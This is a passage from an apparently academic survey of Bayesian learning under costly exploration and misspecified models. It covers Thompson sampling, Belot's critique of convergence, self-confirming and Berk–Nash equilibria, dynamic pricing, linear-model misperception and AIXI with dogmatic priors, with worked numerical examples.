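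Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proves a version of this result for options whose quality can take any value in a range. An experimenter measures several designs, such as versions of a website, to find the best one. The proof assumes that outcomes follow a one-parameter family, such as success or failure with an unknown rate, and that the parameter lies in a bounded range. It also assumes that the prior density is bounded and stays above some positive number for every combination of qualities. A technical condition keeps the likelihoods well behaved at the edges of the range.

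The measurement effort on a design is the sum, over all rounds, of the probability that the policy picks it. If this sum goes to infinity, the posterior for the design's quality concentrates on the true value. If it stays finite, the posterior probability of every interval of possible values stays above some positive number. Here the prior excludes no combination of qualities, so evidence about one design can shift beliefs about another's quality but can never determine it. The experimenter therefore learns a design's quality only by continuing to measure that design.

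Russo also derives how fast the posterior can converge on the best design. Suppose two designs have normal outcomes with variance 1 and true means that differ by 1. If the experimenter devotes a fraction p of n measurements to the worse design, the posterior probability that it is the better one shrinks roughly like e^(−np(1−p)/2). The decay rate is 0.125 per measurement when the designs get equal shares, but drops to 0.024 when the worse design gets only 5% of the measurements.

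Once the posterior gives a design a 95% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling picks another only about once in 20 rounds, and less often as confidence grows. As a result, the error no longer shrinks exponentially in the number of rounds. Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, draws a design from the posterior and measures it with probability one half. Otherwise it keeps drawing until it gets a different design, and measures that. This restores an exponential rate, with an exponent at least half the best possible. In a simulation with five designs whose success rates ran from 0.1 to 0.5, ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%. But an agent that earns rewards from its choices would earn less this way, because in the long run half of its trials would go to inferior options.

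### A theorem about curiosity

The theorem of Li and colleagues concerns an agent that values information directly. In each round, the agent takes the action with the highest value of βI(a) − C(a). I(a) is the information it expects to gain, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of its belief. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is: it is zero for certainty and ln 8, or 2.08, for eight equally likely hypotheses. C(a) is the expected cost, which is never negative. The coefficient β, which they call curiosity, sets how much cost the agent will accept for a unit of information. The theorem has three conditions:

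- **Finite prior entropy.** The entropy H of the prior is finite.
- **Distinguishability.** For each false hypothesis, take the cost it predicts for the chosen action, minus the cost the true hypothesis predicts. Averaged over the false hypotheses by posterior probability, this gap is at least A in every round.
- **Sufficient curiosity.** In every round, β is large enough that βI(a) ≥ C(a) for at least one action.

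Let w be the total posterior probability of the false hypotheses. The theorem then bounds how many rounds T are enough to bring the expected value of w down to ε:

T ≥ βH / (Aε)

If β varies between rounds, the formula uses its largest value. With β = 2, H = ln 8, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 832 rounds. The proof has four steps:

1. By the third condition some action has a score of at least zero, so the chosen action does too, and its βI is at least C.
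2. C is the true hypothesis's expected cost plus w times the average gap. The first part is not negative and the gap is at least A, so C is at least Aw. Each round therefore has an expected information gain of at least Aw/β.
3. The entropy starts at H and cannot fall below zero, so the expected gains of all rounds add up to at most H.
4. The expected values of w over T rounds therefore add up to at most βH/A. Their average is at most βH/(AT), which is no more than ε once T reaches the bound, so the expected value of w is at most ε in at least one round.

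The first two steps hold on any history, but the third uses the agent's own law, because I is the fall in entropy that the agent expects. The conclusion cannot hold under that law, because coherence keeps the agent's expected future belief equal to its present one. If the eight hypotheses start out equally likely, the expected value of w under the agent's law stays at 7/8 and never falls to 0.05.

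A short correction gives a bound under the true law. The agent's law is a mixture in which the true law has weight μ₀(θ*), so no quantity that is always positive or zero can have a true expectation more than 1/μ₀(θ*) times the one the agent calculates. The total information gain is such a quantity. The third step then gives H/μ₀(θ*) instead of H, and the bound becomes

T ≥ βH / (Aε μ₀(θ*))

With a prior of 1/8 on the truth, the number of rounds rises from 832 to 6,655. Francetich and Kreps showed that, under the true law, the expected posterior on the truth never decreases. The bound that the fourth step gives for one round therefore also holds for the last round.

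The distinguishability condition compares predicted costs, which limits what the theorem covers. Suppose a failure costs 1, a success costs 0, and option B's true success rate is 0.8. For B, the false hypothesis predicts a cost of 0.7 and the true one 0.2, so the gap is 0.5. For option A, both predict 0.5, so the gap is zero, and setting A = 0 in the formula makes the bound infinite. An infinite bound is right for an agent that only takes option A, since it learns nothing. But the gap is also zero in a pure experiment where no outcome costs anything, even if the outcomes would quickly reveal the truth. And if B's true rate is 0.3, the false hypothesis is the optimistic one and the gap at B is −0.5, so the condition fails although trials of B are still informative. In both of these cases the accumulated KL divergence grows without bound, so the posterior converges anyway.

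Sufficient curiosity can also be hard to maintain. At the prior of 0.2 on the higher rate, the agent needs a β of about 7 for B to pass the test. If the rate is 0.8 and the agent's belief in it reaches 0.99, the agent has little left to learn from B, but B's expected cost is still about 0.2. The required β rises to about 36, and to about 345 at a belief of 0.999. A fixed β can satisfy the condition indefinitely only if the expected cost shrinks along with the agent's doubt, for example because the right action has zero cost. The condition isn't necessary, though. At a belief of 0.99, this agent would keep taking B with any β, because B also has the lower expected cost.

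Li and colleagues tested the theorem in a small simulated environment, averaging over five runs. Learning stalled when the average gap was negative, and the agent failed to learn reliably when they set β too low. These results agree with the theorem, but the environment was built to match its assumptions.

### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

By Doob's theorem, an agent assigns probability one to converging to the truth on any question that its complete data would settle. Belot considers this certainty arrogant and counts it against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. His main example is an agent that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the sequence eventually repeats, as the binary digits of a fraction do.

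Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to the bits being fair coin tosses, which almost certainly never settle into a repeating pattern. It spreads the rest over all the repeating sequences, with 0.45 on the all-zeros sequence. If the first bit is 0, the weight of the coin hypothesis falls to 0.25 and the all-zeros sequence keeps 0.45, so the probability of repetition rises to at least 0.64. If the next bit is 1, the all-zeros sequence is ruled out. The remaining repeating sequences have a total weight of at most 0.05, against 0.125 for the coin, so the probability of repetition falls to 0.29 or less. If the following bits match a repeating sequence that is still possible, each one halves the weight of the coin hypothesis, and the agent eventually favours repetition again. Another break in the pattern then changes its mind back. Continuing this way produces a sequence on which the agent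 changes its mind for ever.

The agent gives the set of all such sequences probability zero, but the set is typical in the topological sense. This means that if two players take turns adding strings of bits to a sequence, the second player can always force the finished sequence into the set, whatever the first player does. Here the second player only has to change the agent's mind twice on every turn. Belot proves that the same holds for every prior under which no finite amount of data can permanently fix the agent's answer. He accepts that non-Bayesian methods fail on such sequences too, but objects that Bayesians, unlike users of those methods, are not allowed to admit that their method could fail.

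This certainty does not extend to questions that the data would leave open. In Belot's example, tosses of a coin can reveal its bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime, and a Bayesian can recognize this. Similarly, an agent that plans to take only A is certain that it won't learn B's rate.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument depends on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians already deny that rationality requires this axiom. The statistician Bruno de Finetti did so because it forbids a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. If every ticket has probability zero, the sum is zero, and if every ticket has the same positive probability, the sum is infinite. Without the axiom, an agent may give its own failure a positive probability.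 But Doob's theorem then no longer holds in general, so the agent also loses the assurance that its beliefs will converge.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, defend this reply and correct a common reading of Belot, on which rationality forbids giving probability one to any topologically small set. Such a rule would be absurd, because it would forbid treating a coin as fair. Someone who treats a coin as fair is certain that half of the tosses will be heads in the long run, and the sequences with this property form a topologically small set. Belot needs only the weaker claim that modesty should sometimes be permissible, and probabilities without countable additivity permit it.

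Other replies keep the axiom and question how much the typical failures matter. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry goes away if one considers learning from a very large but finite number of observations. In the example above, the agent fails by changing its mind infinitely often, which no finite record can show. *Pride and Probability*, a later paper on the same dispute, identifies several classes of problems in which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, but proves that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems in which it is not.

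*Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) considers agents whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The sequences that guarantee convergence for these agents are exactly the algorithmically random ones, roughly those in which no computable test can find a pattern that the agent's own probabilities make vanishingly unlikely. Randomness here is relative to the agent's prior, so whether the agent will observe such a sequence still depends on how well its prior matches the world.

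## How an agent with a correct model can stay wrong

An agent with a correctly specified model may have good reason to stop exploring before it reaches the truth, because producing evidence against every rival hypothesis can require it to give up more than that evidence is worth.

### What a trial costs

In the two-option example, A's average payoff is 0.5 and the agent expects 0.40 from B, so it expects to lose 0.10 by trying B once. Suppose one trial revealed B's rate. With probability 0.2 the rate would be 0.8, and the agent would choose B from then on and gain 0.3 per round. Otherwise it would go back to A. The average gain is 0.06 per later round. If the agent's discount factor is δ, so that it values a payoff one round later at δ times its amount, the later gains are together worth 0.06 × δ/(1 − δ). That exceeds 0.10 only if δ is above 0.625.

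A real trial yields only a success or a failure, so an agent needs more patience to justify running one. Adding up the payoffs over all possible sequences of trials gives a patience threshold of about 0.81. An agent just above this threshold drops B once its belief in the higher rate falls below the initial 0.2, which happens after an immediate failure, or after a success and then a failure. Even if B's rate is 0.8, such an agent abandons B for good about 41% of the time.

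More patient agents make this mistake less often, but no discount factor below one rules it out. With δ = 0.99, an agent stops trying B after three failures at the start, if it hasn't already. The failures lower its belief in the higher rate to 0.006. Another trial would then give up 0.197 in expected immediate reward, while the expected later gains would be worth only 0.172 even if the trial revealed B's rate. An option with a success rate of 0.8 fails its first three trials in 0.8% of cases.

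### Prices that carry no information

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought this problem into economics by asking whether a seller who prices optimally is certain to learn the demand for its product. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Rothschild found that learning is generally not guaranteed when the seller chooses from a finite set of prices. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that a seller who can choose any price, and so can experiment with small price changes at little cost, can also fail to learn, even with only two possible demand curves, both straight lines.

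Harrison and colleagues work through an example with a myopic seller. Each customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. The two lines cross at p = 1, where both give a probability of 0.5, so an offer at that price yields no evidence about which line is right. If the seller gives the flatter line probability q, the price with the highest expected revenue is

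p = (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q)

This equals 1 when q is 2/3. A seller with that belief charges 1 and learns nothing, so it charges 1 again. It earns 0.50 per customer, but the best price would earn 0.53 if the flatter line is right and 0.54 if the steeper one is.

Sellers with other beliefs can also end up there. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both lines are straight, the belief never crosses 2/3. A seller that starts at 0.5 can therefore end only at 0 (certainty that the steeper line is right) or at 2/3. If the flatter line is right, the belief cannot go to 0, so the seller is sure to get stuck at 2/3. Coherence requires the seller's expected final belief to equal its starting belief of 0.5, so by its own estimate it gets stuck with probability 0.75. Since it considers the two lines equally likely at the start, the probability of getting stuck if the steeper line is right must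 be 0.5.

The price approaches 1 but need not reach it. Near that price, each customer provides information roughly proportional to the squared distance from 1, and this distance shrinks so fast that the total information stays finite. McLennan showed that, for some pairs of lines, the same can happen to a seller who maximizes discounted future profit.

Whether the agent learns the truth depends on how its policy responds to its beliefs. In another example by Harrison and colleagues, the two demand curves are S-shaped and cross at a price of 0.95, where they predict the same demand. As the seller's belief passes 0.54, its best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. No belief leads it to charge 0.95, and it learns the truth exponentially fast. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) likewise found in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation* that whether an agent eventually attains the highest possible payoff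 depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

The seller that charges 1 and the agent that keeps taking A both have self-confirming beliefs. For a single myopic agent, an action a and a belief μ form a self-confirming equilibrium if a maximizes the expected payoff under μ and every hypothesis with positive probability under μ gives the true distribution of a's outcomes.

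Levine and Fudenberg's definition for games requires each player's strategy to be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and requires those beliefs to be correct along the path of play. Nash equilibrium is stricter because each strategy must be a best response to what the others would do, including in situations that never arise.

The difference matters when players disagree about such a situation. Suppose Ann and Bob each earn 1 per round as long as both keep to a routine. If either departs from it, Cara chooses left or right without knowing who departed. Ann would get 3 from departing if Cara chose left and nothing if Cara chose right, and Bob's payoffs are reversed. Ann expects right and Bob expects left, so both keep to the routine, Cara never chooses, and neither Ann nor Bob sees any evidence about what she would do. Both keeping to the routine cannot be a Nash equilibrium,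 because Cara would have to choose left at most one time in three to deter Ann but at least two times in three to deter Bob.

Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) gives a counterexample to Levine and Fudenberg's theorem on the conditions under which every self-confirming equilibrium has the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo show that, with correctly specified models, self-confirming and Nash equilibrium coincide if only one distribution in each player's model matches what that player observes.

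Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium allows any belief that fits the observed play, even one that makes little sense given what a player knows about the others' interests. Ann's observations would never give her a reason to doubt her belief, but knowing that Cara always gains from choosing left would. Stricter versions of the concept take such knowledge into account.

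### Learning a slope from one's own choices

The two-line example might look like a special case, since it needs a price at which both hypotheses agree. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that incomplete learning is the normal result in one of the most familiar statistical models, a straight line with noise:

yₜ = α + βxₜ + εₜ

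The agent chooses xₜ, observes yₜ, and knows neither the intercept α nor the slope β. The noise is normal with variance 1, and the agent's prior over α and β is a normal distribution that rules out no values. The model is therefore correctly specified.

A single value of x reveals only the average outcome at that value. If x is always 8 and the average outcome is 90, the truth could be an intercept of 10 and a slope of 10, or 26 and 8, or any other pair with α + 8β = 90. To separate them, the agent has to vary x. Let Vₜ be the precision of its slope estimate, which is one divided by the posterior variance of β. Bayes' rule gives

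Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + κₜDₜ²

Here Dₜ, the action gap, is the distance between the next action and the average of the past ones, counting the prior as extra past data. The factor κₜ approaches one as observations accumulate. Apart from the prior's contribution, V is the sum of the squared deviations of all actions from their average. Kaji and colleagues prove that, with probability one under the agent's own law, the posterior converges to the truth if V grows without bound. If V stays finite, the actions converge to a single value and the agent correctly predicts the average outcome there, but its slope estimate converges to a wrong number. The probability that the estimate is exactly right is zero, because the final posterior is still spread out and gives any single number probability zero.

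Their main example is a firm that chooses how much to shift its advertising. Its payoff is y − x²/2, where y is sales and x²/2 is the cost. A myopic firm that estimates the slope at b sets x = b. Let α and β both be 10. With full knowledge the firm would choose x = 10, sell 110 on average and earn 60. Now suppose it believes the intercept is 26 and the slope is 8:

| x | Sales the firm expects | True average sales | Payoff the firm expects | True average payoff |
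|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 90 | 58 | 58 |
| 9 | 98 | 100 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 106 | 110 | 56 | 60 |

The firm chooses 8, and its average sales match what it expected. It thinks moving to 10 would cost it 2, when in fact it would gain 2. The firm credits too much of its sales to its baseline and too little to advertising. The opposite error is also self-confirming. A firm that believes in an intercept of −14 and a slope of 12 chooses x = 12, correctly expects sales of 130, and also earns 58. For every slope b that the firm can act on, the belief with intercept 10 + 10b − b² is self-confirming. Kaji and colleagues call these cases Berk–Nash equilibria, a term that also covers misspecified models.

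### Why the gaps shrink

The existence of self-confirming beliefs doesn't show that an agent will reach one. A firm with a spread-out belief changes x whenever its estimate changes, and these small adjustments might together serve as an experiment.

They do not, because the adjustments depend on the information they produce. When the action gap is D, an unexpected outcome ε changes the slope estimate by about Dε/V. The firm sets its next action equal to the new estimate, so the next gap is approximately

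Dₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 + εₜ₊₁/Vₜ) Dₜ

Suppose V is 2 and the firm sees one shock of +1 and one of −1. In either order, the two shocks multiply the gap by 1.5 and by 0.5, leaving it at three quarters of its original size. The multiplier averages one, but the average of its logarithm is negative, so the gap tends to shrink over many rounds. A smaller gap produces less information, so the estimate moves less and the next gap stays small.

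As V grows, the multiplier gets closer to one and the gap shrinks more slowly, so it isn't obvious that V stays finite. Kaji and colleagues devote most of the proof to showing that the gaps still shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum.

The argument requires the agent's action to respond to changes of belief that its current data can't detect. Let h(a, b) be the action the agent would take if it were certain of intercept a and slope b. Raising the slope by a small amount s and lowering the intercept by s times the current action leaves the predicted outcome at that action unchanged. The transversality condition says that the action changes all the same:

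∂h/∂b ≠ h · ∂h/∂a

The advertiser's action is h = b, so the left side is 1, the right side is 0, and the condition holds.

The theorem covers any policy that depends smoothly on the posterior when the posterior is close to certainty. Where the policy is smooth and transversality holds, the agent assigns probability zero to learning the slope. For every true pair (α, β) in that region, except a set of zero area, the slope estimate converges to a wrong value with probability one. The same is true where the policy stays at a limit, such as a spending cap, because the slope can't be learned from a single level of spending. Most smooth policies, in Belot's topological sense of "most", meet the conditions almost everywhere.

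The proof does not assume that the agent optimizes, so the theorem also applies to a rule of thumb such as spending a base amount plus a multiple of the estimated return. Kaji and colleagues apply it to a seller and to a central bank that is learning how its policy affects inflation. The bank's failure to learn does not depend on caution. Uncertainty about the slope keeps its policy close to what it has done before, but a bank that ignores this uncertainty and treats its estimates as exact also fails to learn.

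A second theorem shows that if the prior is concentrated closely enough around a particular wrong belief, such as (26, 8), the posterior stays nearby and converges to a wrong slope with probability as close to one as desired. Earlier work on overconfidence assumed that the agent never revises its belief about the intercept, but here it can revise both coefficients.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 myopic advertisers for 5,000 periods, with α = β = 10 and x limited to the range 0 to 20. All had the same prior, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random shocks to their sales. By the end, their estimates lay very close to the curve of self-confirming beliefs and had almost stopped changing. 56% overestimated their baseline sales and 44% underestimated them. Chance alone produced this split, but someone who saw only the final beliefs might have attributed it to two psychological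 types of advertiser.

### Agents that value information

Both theorems also hold for forward-looking agents, even though they can experiment on purpose and a myopic agent does so only by accident. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves this for any optimal policy with a discount factor below one, including policies that randomize among equally good actions or depend on the whole history.

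A rough calculation for the advertiser shows why patience isn't enough. With slope precision V, its ignorance of the slope costs it 1/(2V) per period on average. Moving x away from its usual value by D costs D²/2 now and raises V by about D², which reduces each later loss by about D²/(2V²). The move pays only if

δ/(1 − δ) > V²

For δ = 0.6, experiments stop being worthwhile once the precision V reaches about 1.2. For δ = 0.99, they stop being worthwhile at about 10, when the slope estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.32. Smaller experiments don't help, because D² appears in both the cost and the benefit. The calculation leaves out what the firm will learn from its later adjustments, but it suggests that patience reduces the final error without removing it.

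The full proof must allow for optimal policies that may not be smooth, since the agent can switch abruptly between actions it considers equally good. Kaji and colleagues show that, near certainty, every optimal action lies very close to the one chosen by some smooth policy. The distance is at most of the order of the square of the action gap plus the remaining uncertainty about the average outcome. A distance this small does not stop the gaps from shrinking.

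They computed approximately optimal policies for δ = 0.6, using a planning horizon of 28 periods, and ran each case 256 times for 1,000 periods. In the advertising case, the true intercept and slope were both 1. Firms whose initial slope estimate was 0.5 ended with a median estimate of 0.53, and those that started at 1.5 ended with a median of 1.36. From a third starting point, the estimate stopped changing near a wrong slope in some runs, while in others the firm was still learning at the end. Finite runs can't establish what happens in the limit, but these results are consistent with the theorem. They also show that an initial error may shrink very little even when the agent takes the value of information into account.

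### Where the result does not apply

Transversality fails for an agent that always aims at a target outcome y*. The agent chooses x so that a + bx = y*, which gives h = (y* − a)/b. If its beliefs change but the predicted outcome at x does not, that outcome is still on target and the agent still chooses x. The shrinking mechanism is therefore absent, and ordinary estimation error keeps the action moving. This error is of order 1/√t after t periods, so the squared gaps add up roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. For one such case, with a prior concentrated around the true values, Kaji and colleagues prove that the agent learns the truth with probability close to one.

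An infinitely patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average payoff, can also learn without lowering that average. If B's rate is 0.3, an agent that tries B with probability 1/t in round t loses only about 2 in total over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0002 per round, and this average loss goes to zero as the rounds continue. Researchers often judge bandit algorithms by whether their total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which implicitly assumes infinite patience. In the straight-line model, any policy with a positive chance of learning the truth in the cases where the theorem applies is suboptimal for every discount factor below one. An algorithm can therefore have excellent long-run guarantees even though no agent with a discount factor below one would choose it.

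The theorems also assume that the agent's own actions are its only source of evidence. Other firms' results, a compulsory experiment or a change in circumstances could reveal the slope. For example, if its cost halved to x²/4, the firm that believes in (26, 8) would double x to 16 and expect sales of 154, but would sell 170 on average. With noise of standard deviation 1, it would notice the error at once.

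### Priors that forbid exploration

In the examples so far, more patience makes an agent more willing to experiment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct priors under which patience need not have this effect. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI maximizes expected discounted reward under a prior that gives positive probability to every environment in a broad class that includes all computable ones. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's model is correctly specified.

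Take any such prior mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however bad. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward for ever once it departs from π. They then mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The new mixture still gives every environment in the class positive probability. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). The agent values a policy by a weighted average of future rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Departing from π yields nothing under ν, so its expected value under the mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it gives the punishing environment ν a probability of 0.99 and will keep to a policy that it expects to yield 0.02, even if another would yield 1. Making the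 agent more patient does not change this, because the punishment it expects for departing is permanent.

A poor prior has a more limited effect on an agent that only predicts. A universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. When a learner predicts a computable sequence, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but the choice can permanently determine AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component can alleviate the problem, and Meulemans and colleagues give Thompson sampling as an example.

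### Is such an agent irrational?

The forward-looking advertiser can work out in advance, from its prior, model and policy, that its slope estimate will converge to a wrong value with probability one. Belot's complaint that Bayesians must be certain of reaching the truth therefore doesn't apply to this agent.

The agent can coherently be certain that its final estimate won't be exactly right and that it will never collect enough data to correct it. It doesn't know whether that estimate will be too high or too low, and its expected final estimate equals its present one. Its final posterior still has positive variance, so it doesn't end up sure of a false slope. Its 95% credible intervals contain the true slope 95% of the time, averaged over the prior.

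By its own standard, the agent had no reason to collect more data, because doing so would have reduced its payoff by more than the data was worth. The objection that it should have collected more has greater force against an agent whose purpose is to find the truth, but the theorems don't cover that agent, since they assume that payoffs depend only on actions and outcomes. The objection also has force against an agent that cares about the future but follows a myopic policy. Kaji and colleagues note that companies can create this mismatch when they tell an automated system, such as an AI agent, to make a recurring decision by maximizing each period's payoff. Even if the company is patient, the system will experiment as little as it would for an impatient one.

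Good coverage on average also doesn't help a firm that began almost certain of (26, 8) when the truth was (10, 10). The firm updates correctly and may act optimally given its belief, so any fault must lie in its prior. The same is true of an agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. Coherence does not rule out that prior, and the agent will never observe evidence against it while it follows π. A critic would have to show that the prior was unreasonable before any data came in, for example because nothing supports the belief that departing from π brings ruin. It is hard to turn that objection into a rule for universal priors, because nobody has found a natural choice of programming language that would exclude the dogmatic ones.

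## Where the posterior goes when no hypothesis is true

The agents in the last examples fail to collect the evidence that would single out a true hypothesis. If every hypothesis in the model is false, no evidence can lead the agent to the truth, but the posterior still changes with each observation. It moves towards the hypotheses that best fit the data, and which hypotheses fit best can depend on the agent's actions.

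### Berk's theorem

The basic result concerns data that the learner does not influence. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. These are the best-fitting hypotheses, the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo give a version with a rate, for independent observations from a fixed distribution Q. It has three assumptions:

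- The hypotheses form a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions.
- The probability of each outcome varies continuously with the hypothesis, and its ratio to the true probability stays within limits that are finite on average. No hypothesis therefore rules out an outcome that occurs.
- The prior density stays above some positive number.

If a closed set of hypotheses contains none of the best-fitting ones, its posterior probability shrinks roughly like e^(−ρt) after t observations, where ρ is the gap between the smallest divergence in that set and the smallest in the whole model.

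To see why, compare two hypotheses θ and θ′. If θ′ were true, each observation would on average lower the log-odds of θ by its divergence, as before. If both are false, the average change is

KL(Q‖Qθ′) − KL(Q‖Qθ)

By the law of large numbers, the log-odds after t observations are about t times this difference, so the odds on the hypothesis with the larger divergence fall exponentially fast. With a continuum of hypotheses, the proof also requires the law to hold for all of them at once, which the first two assumptions ensure. The third assumption is the counterpart of Schwartz's condition on the prior, with the best-fitting hypotheses in place of the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to models in which a hypothesis is an entire unknown curve or distribution, under conditions on the size of the model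 and on the prior probability near the best fit.

The agent in the fair coin example allows only heads rates of 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If it starts with equal probabilities and sees 50 heads in 100 flips, it gives 0.6 a probability of 0.999, and its confidence keeps growing with more flips. Yet 0.6 does not fit well, since 500 heads in 1,000 flips would be more than six standard deviations below the 600 expected at that rate. The agent stays confident because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and the other three fit even worse.

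The best fit can also be right about one feature of the data and wrong about another. Shalizi's blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) considers data that come half from a normal distribution centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both with variance 1. The learner's model contains only single normal distributions with variance 1. The learner correctly learns that the mean is 0 but becomes certain that the data have a variance of 1, when the true variance is 2.

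Berk also found that if several hypotheses fit equally well, the posterior need not converge. Suppose the agent with the fair coin considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which have the same divergence. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so if the agent starts with even odds, they equal three to the power of heads minus tails. That difference is a random walk with no drift, which typically grows like the square root of the number of flips but returns to zero infinitely often. After 10,000 flips, there is about a 98% chance that the odds favour one hypothesis by at least 81 to 1. The agent keeps moving between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75 forever.

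This agent's even odds gave the right probability for the first flip, and learning made its predictions worse. But an exact tie is a special case. If the coin's true rate were 0.51, the posterior would eventually settle on 0.75, though after 10,000 flips it would still have about a 2% chance of putting more weight on 0.25.

### When actions determine the best fit

Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B and considers two hypotheses, both false:

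| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| θ₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| θ₂ | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the agent only takes A, the divergence is 0.02 for θ₁ and 0.09 for θ₂, so the posterior settles on θ₁. If it only takes B, the divergences are 0.18 and 0.03, and the posterior settles on θ₂. Which hypothesis fits best depends on what the agent does, so we can't use Berk's theorem to predict where the posterior will go until we know the agent's behaviour.

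Esponda and Pouzo therefore weight the divergence by how often the agent takes each action. If σ(a) is the share of rounds in which it takes action a, the misfit of hypothesis θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) KL(Q(· | a) ‖ Qθ(· | a))

These weights arise for the same reason as in Berk's theorem. Each round adds to the log-odds a term whose average depends on the action taken, so over many rounds each action contributes in proportion to its frequency. They prove that if the agent's behaviour converges to σ, its posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that minimize K(σ, θ).

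Behaviour determines the best fit, the best fit determines the belief, and the belief determines behaviour. A steady state must reproduce itself through all three steps. A pattern of action σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief such that

1. every action that σ uses is optimal given the belief, and
2. the belief puts probability one on hypotheses that minimize K(σ, θ).

In a game, both conditions must hold for every player, and the true distribution of a player's outcomes depends on what the others do.

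In the example, always taking A is an equilibrium because the posterior then concentrates on θ₁, under which A is better. Always taking B is also an equilibrium, because the posterior then concentrates on θ₂, under which B is better. The agent earns 0.5 per round in one and 0.7 in the other. In a third equilibrium, the agent takes B in 30% of rounds. At that frequency the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, and an agent that gives θ₁ a probability of 5/7 is indifferent between A and B.

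Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists when players have finitely many actions and outcomes. They assume that the model is closed and bounded, and that any hypothesis that rules out a possible outcome has hypotheses arbitrarily close to it that rule out none. The standard proof for Nash equilibrium fails because a player's set of best responses may not be convex. Esponda and Pouzo instead add small random changes to the payoffs, find a fixed point among beliefs, and let the changes shrink to zero. Sometimes the only equilibrium is mixed even for a single agent, as with a monopolist whose price never settles.

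They also show that if Bayesian players settle into a pattern of behavior with positive probability, that pattern is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers myopic players whose payoffs vary slightly at random, and it does not guarantee that they settle into one.

### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases

If the model is correctly specified, the true hypothesis has a weighted divergence of zero whatever the agent does. Every other best-fitting hypothesis must also have a divergence of zero, so it gives the right outcome probabilities for every action the agent takes, and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the best-fitting hypotheses also agree with each other about the actions the agent does not take, they are right about those actions too, because the true hypothesis is one of them. Each player's beliefs are then correct about all of its actions, so the equilibrium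 is a Nash equilibrium.

In a game, a model that looks wrong can meet these conditions. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, unemployment depends only on how far inflation exceeds what the public expected, but the government believes unemployment depends on inflation itself. Suppose unemployment is 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation), apart from noise, and the government wants to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. In equilibrium, the government chooses an inflation rate of 2.5, the public expects 2.5, and the government believes unemployment is 6.25 − 0.5 × inflation. That formula is correct as long as the public expects 2.5, so the government chooses the same policy as it would in the Nash equilibrium, where it understands the role of expectations.

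An agent with a misspecified model can also be wrong about the outcomes of the actions it takes. Esponda and Pouzo formalize a story by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback and some noise, and so overlooks regression to the mean.

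An instructor who praises everyone above average and criticizes everyone below will find that criticized students improve by 0.8 on average and praised students get worse by 0.8. An instructor who cares about the second performance then has a reason to criticize some good work too. Suppose dishonest feedback carries a reputational penalty of twice the distance between the student's first performance and the average. In equilibrium the instructor criticizes every performance below 0.88, which covers 81% of students, and believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. These estimates differ from 0.8 because the instructor's policy has changed which students get praised.

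### When actions change the situation

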